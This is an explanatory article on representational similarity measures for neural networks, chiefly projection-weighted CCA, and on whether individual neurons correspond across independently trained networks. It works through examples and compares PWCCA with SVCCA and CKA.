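# Projection-weighted CCA and whether individual neurons correspond across neural networks

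## What it means to compare neurons in two trained networks

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) measures how similar two layers of artificial neural networks are. It compares the layers using weighted sums of their neurons, without pairing individual neurons. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio developed it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), after earlier work had found such pairings hard to establish. Other researchers have kept trying to pair neurons directly.

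Both lines of work start from the observation that networks trained from different random weights can reach nearly the same accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet (an image classifier from 2012) on the same photographs, varying only the random starting weights. On a separate set of validation images, each network's first guess was right between 58.65% and 58.84% of the time. These close scores do not settle whether the four networks work alike inside, because two models with similar outputs may use dissimilar internal representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

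If two networks are trained from different random starting weights, does each neuron in network A have a counterpart in network B that responds to the same inputs?

### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and puts each total through a nonlinearity, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights start random, and training adjusts them. A *neuron*, or unit, is one coordinate of a layer's output after the nonlinearity.

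A convolutional layer applies each of its small sets of weights at every position of an image. One neuron in such a layer means one channel, which is the whole grid of outputs that a single set of weights produces. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) count neurons this way in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, which compares language models with between about 40 thousand and 2 million neurons.

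Comparing neurons requires a description of what each one does. A complete description would list the neuron's output for every possible input, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dismissed as infeasible. They also wanted to know how neurons respond to a particular kind of data, such as natural images, so they used the neuron's outputs over a fixed, finite set of inputs. This list is the neuron's *activation vector*. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, prefer it to the neuron's incoming weights because it captures the neuron as a function from inputs to outputs and reflects which inputs actually occur.

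Setting the activation vectors of a whole layer side by side gives the *activation matrix*, with one row per input and one column per neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation, and comparing neurons means comparing its columns. Morcos and colleagues warn that some authors also use "activation vector" for a row, meaning the whole layer's response to a single input.

Suppose networks A and B each have three neurons in the layer being compared, and both receive the same four pictures. The outputs here are invented.

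| Picture | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Car | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The activation vector of A2 is (3, 1, 2, 2). The first three columns of numbers form A's activation matrix and the last three form B's.

### Measuring whether two neurons respond alike

*Pearson correlation* measures how far two lists of numbers rise and fall together. For activation vectors u and v with means ū and v̄, it is

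$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar{u})(v_i - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar{u})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2}}$$

where i runs over the inputs. A value of 1 means that one list is an exact rescaling of the other, give or take a constant. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that one list falls in step as the other rises.

To correlate A2 with B1, we first subtract their means, 2 and 1, which leaves (1, −1, 0, 0) for A2 and (1, −1, −1, 1) for B1. The products for the four pictures are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 2. The squared deviations sum to 2 for A2 and 4 for B1, so the denominator is √2 × √4, or about 2.83. The correlation is 2 / 2.83, or about 0.71.

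The same calculation for all nine pairs gives:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| A3 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

A1 has a perfect counterpart in B3, even though B3's outputs are three times as large. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of a neuron's outputs. It also doesn't matter that A's first neuron matches B's third, because reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged (permutation symmetry). A2 has no perfect counterpart. It correlates equally well with B1 and B2, but not perfectly with either.

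Whether 0.71 should count as a match is partly a matter of convention. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) concede in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that there is no principled threshold above which a neuron counts as shared between models.

Correlation could also miss a strong relation that is not linear. Li and colleagues checked for this by repeating their matching with mutual information, which measures any kind of dependence, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reading the internal mechanisms of vision models, raises the harder objection that neurons can correlate highly while detecting different things. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. High correlation over natural data is good evidence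 that two neurons have the same function, but someone still has to check what each one detects.

### Linear combinations, subspaces and rotations

No single neuron in network B matches A2 or A3, but B retains all the information in both. A *linear combination* of neurons is a weighted sum of their activation vectors. Subtracting A3 from A2, picture by picture, gives (2, 0, 0, 2), which is B1. Adding them gives (4, 2, 4, 2), which is B2. In the other direction, A2 is half of B1 plus half of B2, and A3 is half of B2 minus half of B1.

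The *subspace* spanned by a set of neurons consists of all vectors that are linear combinations of those neurons. Every neuron in A is a linear combination of neurons in B, and vice versa, so the two layers span the same subspace. This is a sensible standard of sameness, as Wang and colleagues explain, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of what it receives. If two layers span the same subspace, then for any weights the next layer puts on A's neurons, there are weights on B's neurons that give the same sum for every input in the set.

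Four pictures keep the arithmetic short but are far too few for a real test, because with so few inputs almost any two layers look alike. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Their result covers any similarity index (a single number for how alike two representations are) that ignores all reversible linear recombinations of neurons. Such an index gives the same score to all representations whose activation vectors span every possible pattern over the inputs, which can happen as soon as a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs. Actual studies use much more data. Gurnee and colleagues computed their correlations over 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

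A *rotation* is a linear recombination that turns the axes without stretching or skewing anything. We can plot each picture as a point, with A2's output on the horizontal axis and A3's on the vertical. The cat lies at (3, 1), the dog at (1, 1), the car at (2, 2) and the truck at (2, 0). If we use B1 and B2 as the axes instead, the cat lies at (2, 4), the dog at (0, 2), the car at (0, 4) and the truck at (2, 2). The new arrangement is the old one turned by 45 degrees and enlarged by a factor of about 1.41. The pictures therefore keep their relative distances, but the axes, which represent the individual neurons, point in different directions.

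Other linear recombinations distort the arrangement. Networks A and B have the same span, but over all three neurons, the distance from cat to dog grows from 2 in A to 2.83 in B. The distance from cat to car grows much more, from 2.45 to 6.32, because B3 stretches A1 threefold.

Researchers disagree about whether such a distortion should count as a difference. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should not, because a following linear layer could always undo it. Kornblith and colleagues replied that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step during training, is sensitive to the scale of activations. They added that networks trained from different starting weights agree on their directions of largest variation. In their view, a similarity index should ignore rotations and uniform rescaling, but no broader class of transformations.

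Klabunde and colleagues arrange these options in a hierarchy. Reorderings of neurons are a special case of rotations (if mirror images count as rotations), and rotations are a special case of reversible linear maps. They also note that ignoring rotations makes no sense when the axes have their own meanings, as in word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Researchers try to match neurons across trained networks to find out whether the neurons are axes of that sort.

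### Three claims of rising strength

"The two networks learned the same thing" can mean at least three different things, and people often cite evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the two layers carry the same information, meaning that some function, however complicated, recovers B's activations from A's, and some function does the reverse. A stronger claim is that the layers span the same subspace, so that weighted sums of each layer's activations are enough to recover the other's. The strongest claim is that individual neurons match, so that each neuron in A has its own partner in B with a nearly proportional activation vector.

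Matching neurons imply a shared subspace (give or take a constant, which the next layer can absorb), and a shared subspace implies shared information, but neither converse holds. A third network whose neurons output the squares of A's outputs would have the same information as A, because A's outputs are never negative and taking square roots recovers them. Weighted sums of the squares would not in general recover them, so the subspaces would differ. Networks A and B in the table share a subspace exactly, but only one neuron in three has a counterpart.

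Raghu and colleagues give a small example of that second gap in trained networks. They trained two networks with four hidden layers each on a toy regression task, starting from different random weights. The most active neurons in the last hidden layer looked quite different between the two networks. When the researchers instead looked for the best-correlated linear combinations of neurons, the leading pairs looked almost identical, apart from an occasional flip of sign.

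The neurons of two networks may also correspond only in part. Some neurons may have close partners while others have none, and a neuron without a partner may still be a combination of two or three neurons in the other network, as A2 is. Li and colleagues treat these patterns as signs of different kinds of code. If every neuron had a partner, they would suspect a *local* code, in which single neurons carry the features. If predicting one network's neurons required a dense mixture of all the neurons in the other, the code would be *fully distributed*, and a single neuron would be one of many equally good axes for the same subspace.

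Two networks may differ in training data, size or architecture as well as in starting weights, and how similar we should expect them to be depends on which of these differ. Gurnee and colleagues treat different random starting weights as the smallest of these changes, and study it first to get a rough bound on how much similarity to expect across larger ones.

### Why the answer matters for interpretability

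Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network does from its internal parts. This is slow work, because establishing what one neuron or small group of neurons computes can take many separate experiments. If neurons recur across networks, an explanation found in one model may carry over to another. Olah and colleagues imagined that, in the most favourable case, researchers could catalogue features across models in a "periodic table of visual features". If neurons mostly do not recur, researchers have to start work on single neurons again with each model, and Olah and colleagues concluded that the field would then need to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society. Gurnee and colleagues similarly conclude that when every model differs, detailed manual study makes less sense and automated methods make more. Even if neurons do recur, researchers need a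 way to recognise the counterpart in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that the position of an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between words) within its layer is arbitrary, so a finding about head 1 of layer 3 in one model is no guide to head 1 of layer 3 in another.

Comparing individual neurons across networks assumes that single neurons are worth explaining, which much of the field had come to doubt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the reasons for this doubt, including that one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. Their own tests on language models suggest that the doubt went too far, because a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.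 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that most neurons in the language model they studied have a single function or one that far outweighs the rest. Neither result shows that a neuron with a clear function in one model has a counterpart in another.

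## How projection-weighted CCA compares layers without matching neurons

In 2015, Li and colleagues tried to pair neurons one to one across networks, but many neurons had no good match. Two years later, Raghu and colleagues avoided the need for pairing by using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique that Harold Hotelling published in 1936. CCA takes two sets of measurements and finds the weighted sums of each set that correlate most strongly with each other. For two layers of neurons, the result is a list of correlations, one for each pair of weighted sums. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages this list into a single score, using a weighting that Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018.

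### Canonical correlation analysis step by step

Let X be the n × p₁ matrix of activations for a layer of p₁ neurons in one network on n inputs. Let Y be the n × p₂ matrix for a layer of p₂ neurons in another network on the same inputs. CCA finds the weight vectors w and s for which Xw, a weighted sum of the first layer's neurons, and Ys, a weighted sum of the second layer's, correlate as strongly as possible.

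The calculation begins by centering, which means subtracting each neuron's mean from its outputs. Next come three covariance matrices. Σ_XX holds the covariances between neurons within the first layer, Σ_YY holds those within the second, and Σ_XY holds the covariance of each neuron in the first layer with each neuron in the second. In these terms, the correlation to maximise is

$$\rho = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{XY}\, s}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_{XX}\, w}\,\sqrt{s^\top \Sigma_{YY}\, s}}$$

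Neurons within a layer usually correlate with one another and differ in scale, which complicates the search. *Whitening* removes both complications. Multiplying X by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix replaces the neurons with an equal number of mixtures, which all have variance 1 and do not correlate with each other. Doing the same to Y leaves a single matrix of covariances between the two whitened layers:

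$$M = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$$

A singular value decomposition (SVD) then factors M as UΛVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Λ is zero except along its diagonal, which contains the *canonical correlations* ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, in descending order. Each correlation lies between 0 and 1, and there are as many as there are neurons in the smaller layer.

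The i-th column of U, u_i, determines the i-th *canonical direction* of the first layer, h_i = XΣ_XX^(−1/2)u_i. Like a neuron's activation vector, h_i has one number per input, but it usually combines the activations of many neurons. The correlation between h_i and its partner direction in the second layer is ρ_i. Canonical directions within a layer are uncorrelated, so each pair captures something the earlier pairs do not.

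The invented activations from the previous section make a small enough case to work by hand. Take only neurons A1 and A2 from network A, and B1 and B2 from network B. A1 and A2 do not correlate with each other, and neither do B1 and B2, so whitening merely rescales them. M is therefore just the table of correlations between the two pairs:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

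Its singular values are 1 and 0. The canonical correlation of 1 is between A2 and the sum of B1 and B2, because A2 is half of B1 plus half of B2. Matching A2 to a single neuron would give a correlation of at most 0.71. The canonical correlation of 0 is for A1, whose counterpart, B3, is missing from this comparison.

Whitening removes differences in scale and correlations between a layer's neurons, so any invertible linear transformation of the layer, such as reordering, rotating or stretching it, leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. This also lets CCA compare layers with different numbers of neurons.

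A neuron in a convolutional layer can be defined in more than one way. When Raghu and colleagues compared the same layer in two networks, they treated every position in every image as a separate input, so each channel remained one neuron. When they compared different layers, whose positions do not line up, they treated every position of every channel as a separate neuron. Morcos and colleagues instead averaged each channel over all positions. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 64 neurons if each channel counts as one, but 65,536 if each position of each channel does.

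### From a plain average to a weighted one

Raghu and colleagues' index, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first uses an SVD of each layer's activation matrix to rank the layer's directions by how much the activations vary along them. It keeps the fewest top-ranked directions that account for 99% of the variation, runs CCA on those directions, and takes the unweighted mean of the canonical correlations.

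The trimming is needed because CCA alone cannot distinguish signal from noise. Raghu and colleagues imagine comparing a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers that both contain the original 50 dimensions. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one of the larger layers and useful in the other, yet CCA gives identical correlations for both comparisons. Removing low-variance directions first distinguishes the two cases, provided that the noise is small.

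Trained layers seem to contain many dispensable directions. Raghu and colleagues took a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and restricted a layer of 512 neurons to its top 25 SVCCA directions. The network remained nearly as accurate without retraining.

Morcos and colleagues objected that a plain mean gives all the remaining directions equal weight. To test whether equal weighting was justified, they compared a layer's activations at points throughout training with its activations at the end. They used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and recurrent language models, which read text one token at a time. In all of them, many canonical correlations kept changing well after performance had levelled off.

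Morcos and colleagues then compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and identified the 100 directions that had changed least and the 100 that had changed most. The stable directions remained stable for the rest of training, while the unstable ones kept drifting. They concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise, which the network does not need for good performance. If so, including them in an average makes two networks look less alike than they are.

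Their remedy was to weight each canonical correlation by how much of the first layer's activity its direction accounts for. With x_j as the centered activation vector of neuron j, and each h_i rescaled to length 1, the weight is

$$\alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, x_j \rangle\right|$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. A direction gets a large weight if many neurons lie partly along it, or if a few very active ones do. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1, and the PWCCA distance is

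$$d = 1 - \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_k \alpha_k}\,\rho_i$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, x₁ = 3h₁ and x₂ = 2h₁ + 0.5h₂, and the canonical correlations with another layer are 0.95 for h₁ and 0.20 for h₂. The weight of h₁ is 3 + 2 = 5, and the weight of h₂ is 0.5. PWCCA is then (5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) / 5.5, or about 0.88, and the distance is 0.12. The plain mean is 0.575 because it weights both directions equally, even though h₂ contributes much less to the neurons than h₁.

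The weights come from only the first of the two layers being compared, so the score can depend on their order. In the comparison of A1 and A2 with B1 and B2, putting network A first gives a weight of 1.41 to the direction with correlation 1 and a weight of 2 to the direction with correlation 0, so the score is 1.41 / 3.41, or 0.41. Putting network B first gives the two directions equal weights and a score of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that this asymmetry means the measure is not strictly a distance.

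Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial pairs of layers with a shared signal and unshared noise. As they increased the share of noise dimensions, the plain mean fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and the projection-weighted mean hardly moved. The test shows that PWCCA discounts noise when the noise is faint. They presented the idea that faint directions in real networks are unimportant as a hypothesis, and later work has given some reason to doubt it.

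### What Morcos and colleagues found with PWCCA in 2018

Morcos and colleagues compared networks that had learned to generalise with networks that had memorised their training data. They trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five on the same pictures with random labels, which were the same for all five. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. All ten networks reached almost zero training error.

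In the early layers, PWCCA distances were about the same for all pairs of networks, perhaps because any network needs features such as edge detectors, whatever its labels. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to each other than the networks trained on random labels were. The networks trained on random labels were no closer to each other than to those trained on correct labels, even though they had all memorised the same labels. Plain CCA showed broadly the same pattern, but it did not show the increase in similarity among the networks trained on correct labels over the last two layers.

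Even the distances between those networks stayed well above zero in the later layers, which Morcos and colleagues took to mean that the solutions were quite diverse.

In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues varied the number of channels per layer and trained five networks of each size. Wide networks of the same size were much more similar to each other than narrow ones were. Comparing layers of different sizes can bias CCA, so they always used 128 random channels from the final layer. They expected this to exaggerate the distance between the larger networks, if anything, since it left out more of their channels.

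Pairs of networks with a smaller PWCCA distance were more accurate on test images, with a correlation of −0.96. Morcos and colleagues computed the distance from training images alone, so they suggested that it might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set. But the networks differed in width, and wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so the correlation doesn't show whether more similar pairs of the same width are also more accurate.

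The largest experiment used 200 networks with identical architectures, different starting weights and a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Based on the distances between their eighth layers, the networks formed five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates. One cluster was very different from the other four. The networks still reached similar training error, and many had similar test accuracy.

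An earlier study, also led by Morcos, had found clusters among the same networks by deleting channels and recording how quickly performance fell. The two sets of clusters matched almost perfectly. This is the best evidence in the 2018 paper that PWCCA detects real differences between networks, because the deletion test does not use correlations between layers.

### The objection from centered kernel alignment

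In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues argued that CCA and its variants were a poor basis for comparing networks. Part of their case was the theorem about wide layers from the previous section. If X and Y have the same number of neurons and both span every possible pattern over the inputs, then XA = Y for some invertible matrix A. An index that always gives X and XA the same score must therefore give X and Y the same score.

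Four pictures were too few for a real test because centering makes each neuron's four outputs sum to zero. That leaves only three independent dimensions, which any three linearly independent neurons fill. All three canonical correlations between networks A and B are therefore 1.

The theorem does not strictly apply to PWCCA, because its weights can change when neurons recombine. But once the second layer spans every pattern, all the canonical correlations are 1, so their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights are. Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are examples in the whole training set.

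Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), first measures how similar each layer makes each pair of inputs, and then compares the two patterns of similarity. If similarity between inputs means the dot product of their activations, the result is linear CKA. For centered X and Y it equals

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

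where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. For networks A and B this sum is 160, the denominator is about 178.5, and CKA is about 0.90. The shortfall from 1 comes from the unequal stretching of the axes. If we leave out A1 and B3, the two layers differ only by a rotation and a uniform enlargement, and CKA is exactly 1.

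Linear CKA and CCA can both be written as sums over pairs of *principal components*, which are a layer's uncorrelated directions ranked by variance. CCA treats all pairs equally, while linear CKA multiplies each pair's contribution by the variances of both components, so high-variance directions dominate. PWCCA also favours prominent directions, but it measures prominence in only one of the two layers.

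Kornblith and colleagues tested the indexes on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, each trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each index to find the most similar layer in another copy. They reasoned that a good index should match layers at the same depth. They excluded the output layer, leaving nine layers, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. PWCCA was right 11.1% of the time, and linear CKA 99.3%.

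They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using activations on 75,804 tokens. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, and each sublayer normalised the activations, rescaled them, applied attention or a feed-forward network, and then added the result to its original input. Activations can be taken after any of these four operations. The table gives the percentage of layers that each index identified correctly. "RBF CKA" is a version of CKA that gives more weight to inputs lying close together.

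| Index | Convolutional network | Transformer: after normalising | After rescaling | After attention or feed-forward | After adding the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, plain mean | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| SVCCA, plain mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
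| RBF CKA | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points in the Transformer, including by 88.5% to 78.6% after normalising. So PWCCA can help find corresponding layers in some networks, despite its failure on convolutional ones. Layer size may explain part of this difference, because it affects CCA scores, and the Transformer's layers were all equally wide while the convolutional network's layers varied in size. RBF CKA did well everywhere, but only with a suitable setting for how close together inputs must lie to count as similar. With the narrowest setting that Kornblith and colleagues tried, its accuracy after normalising fell to 76.5%.

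Rescaling each neuron separately cannot change the canonical correlations, so the plain CCA score in the table stays at 85.3% after that step. CKA scores do change, and they revealed a consistent difference in scale between attention and feed-forward sublayers that CCA could not detect.

### Later comparisons of similarity indexes

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed another criterion for an index, which is that it should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that do not. They worked mainly with BERT, an early Transformer language model, and added an older measure to the comparison, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is how far apart two layers remain after the best possible rotation of one onto the other.

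One experiment compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of its counterpart than from any other layer in its own model, including the first and last. CKA and Procrustes were better at rating layers at the same depth as similar.

CKA had the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and tested how well a simple classifier could still identify the sentiment of a sentence from what was left. With all components present, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then checked how much they had to delete before each index gave a larger distance than it gave for a change of seed. PWCCA reached that point with about 55% of the components deleted, when accuracy had fallen to 75%. Procrustes reached it at about 85%,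 with accuracy at 70%, and CKA only at 97%, with accuracy at 63%.

The smallest 55% of components contributed five percentage points of accuracy, so low-variance directions are not all noise. This is relevant to the assumption behind PWCCA's weights, which discount such directions. CKA discounts them far more heavily.

Ding and colleagues then used rank correlations to measure how closely each index tracked differences in performance across large collections of models. PWCCA was the weakest of the three when models varied in layer depth and seed (0.83 on the sentiment task, against 0.91 for CKA). It was the strongest when the researchers deleted components (0.87, against 0.75 for CKA), and also on 100 copies of BERT that had been fine-tuned with different seeds and differed widely in how well they handled misleading sentences (0.57). In the BERT test, some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the random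 seed, which had looked like a fault in the first test, reflected real differences in behaviour. Averaged over all the language tests, Procrustes scored 0.58, CKA 0.56 and PWCCA 0.54. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for their vision models because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a much broader comparison, also found no overall winner among 24 similarity measures across six tests on graph, language and vision networks. CCA-based measures generally did worse than measures that align layers, compare similarities between inputs or compare each input's nearest neighbours. PWCCA's results were erratic. In a test of whether similarity falls as layers get further apart within a network, where 1 is a perfect score, PWCCA scored 1.00 on BERT but only 0.11 on ResNet18, an image classifier. CKA scored 0.96 and 0.87 on the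 same two networks.

Another ReSi test resembles the 2018 experiment with random labels. An index scores well if it gives higher similarity to networks trained with the same degree of label randomisation than to networks trained with different degrees. For ResNet18, PWCCA scored 0.81 and CKA 1.00. But Morcos and colleagues had reported that memorising networks are no more alike than networks from different groups, and they treated this as a property of the networks. If they were right, it is not obvious that a good index should get a perfect score on this test. Such benchmarks depend on knowing beforehand which networks are similar.

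A more basic problem is that two unrelated layers can get a high score. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, generated pairs of independent random datasets with varying numbers of inputs and dimensions. The CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA scores ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, where 1 means perfect similarity. The researchers left SVCCA and PWCCA out of several later experiments because the calculations were numerically unstable. However, both methods handled outliers better than CKA. When 2% of the inputs moved far from their original positions, the CKA score fell almost to zero, while the SVCCA and PWCCA scores fell only moderately.

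*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain the high scores. For independent layers whose dimensions are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the squared covariances between the layers sum to p₁p₂/(n − 1) on average. Dividing by the p₁ directions of the smaller layer gives roughly p₂/(n − 1) per squared canonical correlation. With 500 neurons in each layer and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.5, even though the layers are unrelated. With 100,000 inputs, it drops to about 0.005.

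Gröger and colleagues correct for this by randomly reordering the inputs for one of the two layers, so that the response to one picture is paired with the response to another, and recalculating the score. They repeat this 200 times to see what scores arise by chance. The corrected score is 0 unless the real score exceeds about 95% of the shuffled ones. Above that threshold, it rises to a maximum of 1. The procedure works for any index, including PWCCA.

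The correction can overturn published conclusions. Earlier work found that as language models become more capable, their representations grow more similar to those of vision models. Gröger and colleagues re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and SVCCA no longer rose with capability. Measures based on which inputs are nearest neighbours still rose with capability.

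Morcos and colleagues compared a sample of 128 channels from every network, whatever its width, which prevented wider networks from looking more alike merely because they had more dimensions. However, *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that measuring only some of a layer's neurons distorts both SVCCA and CKA.

### What a PWCCA score implies about individual neurons

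A high PWCCA score does not pair any neurons, because a canonical direction can mix every neuron in a layer.

Raghu and colleagues tested how widely these directions are spread across neurons. They kept only a layer's top 20 SVCCA directions, then instead kept only the 100 neurons that mattered most to those directions. Accuracy was lower with the 100 neurons than with the 20 directions, so they inferred that each direction was spread over at least five neurons on average.

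Neurons can have exact counterparts in another network even when CCA returns directions that mix many of them. Suppose that network B is a copy of network A with its neurons in a different order. Every canonical correlation is then 1, and nothing in CCA favours single neurons over mixtures of them. Any set of uncorrelated mixtures that spans the layer is an equally good solution, so the calculation may return directions that involve every neuron.

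PWCCA depends partly on the first layer's individual neurons, because each weight is a sum of absolute values over those neurons. In the earlier example, where x₁ = 3h₁ and x₂ = 2h₁ + 0.5h₂, rotating the two neurons by 45 degrees gives the new neurons (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The subspace is the same, so the canonical correlations are still 0.95 and 0.20. But the weights change from 5 and 0.5 to about 4.24 and 0.71, and PWCCA falls from 0.88 to 0.84. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list PWCCA as sensitive to rotations, unlike plain CCA and CKA.

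The sensitivity comes from using absolute values. Kornblith and colleagues proved that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns PWCCA into ordinary linear regression, provided that the first layer has no more neurons than the second:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i \alpha'_i\,\rho_i^2}{\sum_i \alpha'_i}, \qquad \alpha'_i = \sum_j \langle h_i, x_j \rangle^2$$

Here R² is the share of the first layer's total variance that weighted sums of the second layer's neurons can predict. Each squared dot product is the part of a neuron's variation that lies along h_i, and ρ_i² is the fraction of that variation the second layer can predict. In the example, the rotation leaves the squared weights at 13 and 0.25 and R² at 0.89.

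PWCCA's dependence on the neuron axes is therefore a by-product of the formula and not a test of whether two networks share those axes. The second layer's neurons affect the score only through the subspace they span, so replacing them with any reversible mixture of themselves changes neither the correlations nor the weights. If network B were an exact copy of network A, PWCCA would be 1, and it would stay 1 even if we reversibly mixed B's neurons until none of them resembled any neuron in A.

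## Why trained networks have no ready-made neuron correspondence

The starting weights are random and training does not reserve roles for particular neurons, so any neuron in a layer can take on any role. Neuron 17 in one network is therefore no more likely to match neuron 17 in another than to match neuron 60. A search through the possible pairs can correct for this difference in order, and a measure that ignores scale can correct for differences in the size of the neurons' outputs. Even then, two networks may spread the same *features* (properties of the input that a network detects, such as fur or a curved edge) over their neurons in different ways, or they may learn different features.

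### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Take a small network with inputs u and v, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(u - v), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2v), \qquad \text{output} = 3h_1 + h_2$$

For u = 5 and v = 1, the neurons output 4 and 2, and the network outputs 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. If we swap the two neurons along with their output weights, the neurons output 2 and 4, and the network outputs 2 + 3 × 4, which is again 14. The two versions also give the same output for every other input.

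A network with one hidden layer computes W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where W₁ and b₁ are the hidden layer's weights and constants and W₂ holds the next layer's weights. We can reorder the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere, by replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. ReLU acts on each number separately, so reordering before it has the same effect as reordering after it. Pᵀ then cancels P, and the network's output stays the same.

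A layer of n neurons has n! orderings. The first layer of the networks that Li and colleagues compared has 96 channels, which gives about 10^150 orderings. Their two largest hidden layers, with 4,096 neurons each, have more than 10^13,000 each. Standard algorithms can find the best one-to-one pairing between two such first layers without trying every ordering, using only the 96 × 96 = 9,216 correlations between their neurons.

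The neurons in one layer cannot always be reordered independently of those in other layers. Many networks have residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later layer's, neuron by neuron. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that layers connected this way must all change together to preserve the network's function.

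We can also rescale a neuron without changing the network's output, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive number c. If we double the incoming weights of h₁, it outputs ReLU(2u − 2v), which is 8 for the same input. If we also halve its outgoing weight, the network outputs 1.5 × 8 + 2 = 14, as before. If a neuron adds a constant before applying ReLU, we must double that constant too. Negative factors do not work. For example, a factor of −1 would give ReLU an input of −4, which it would replace with zero.

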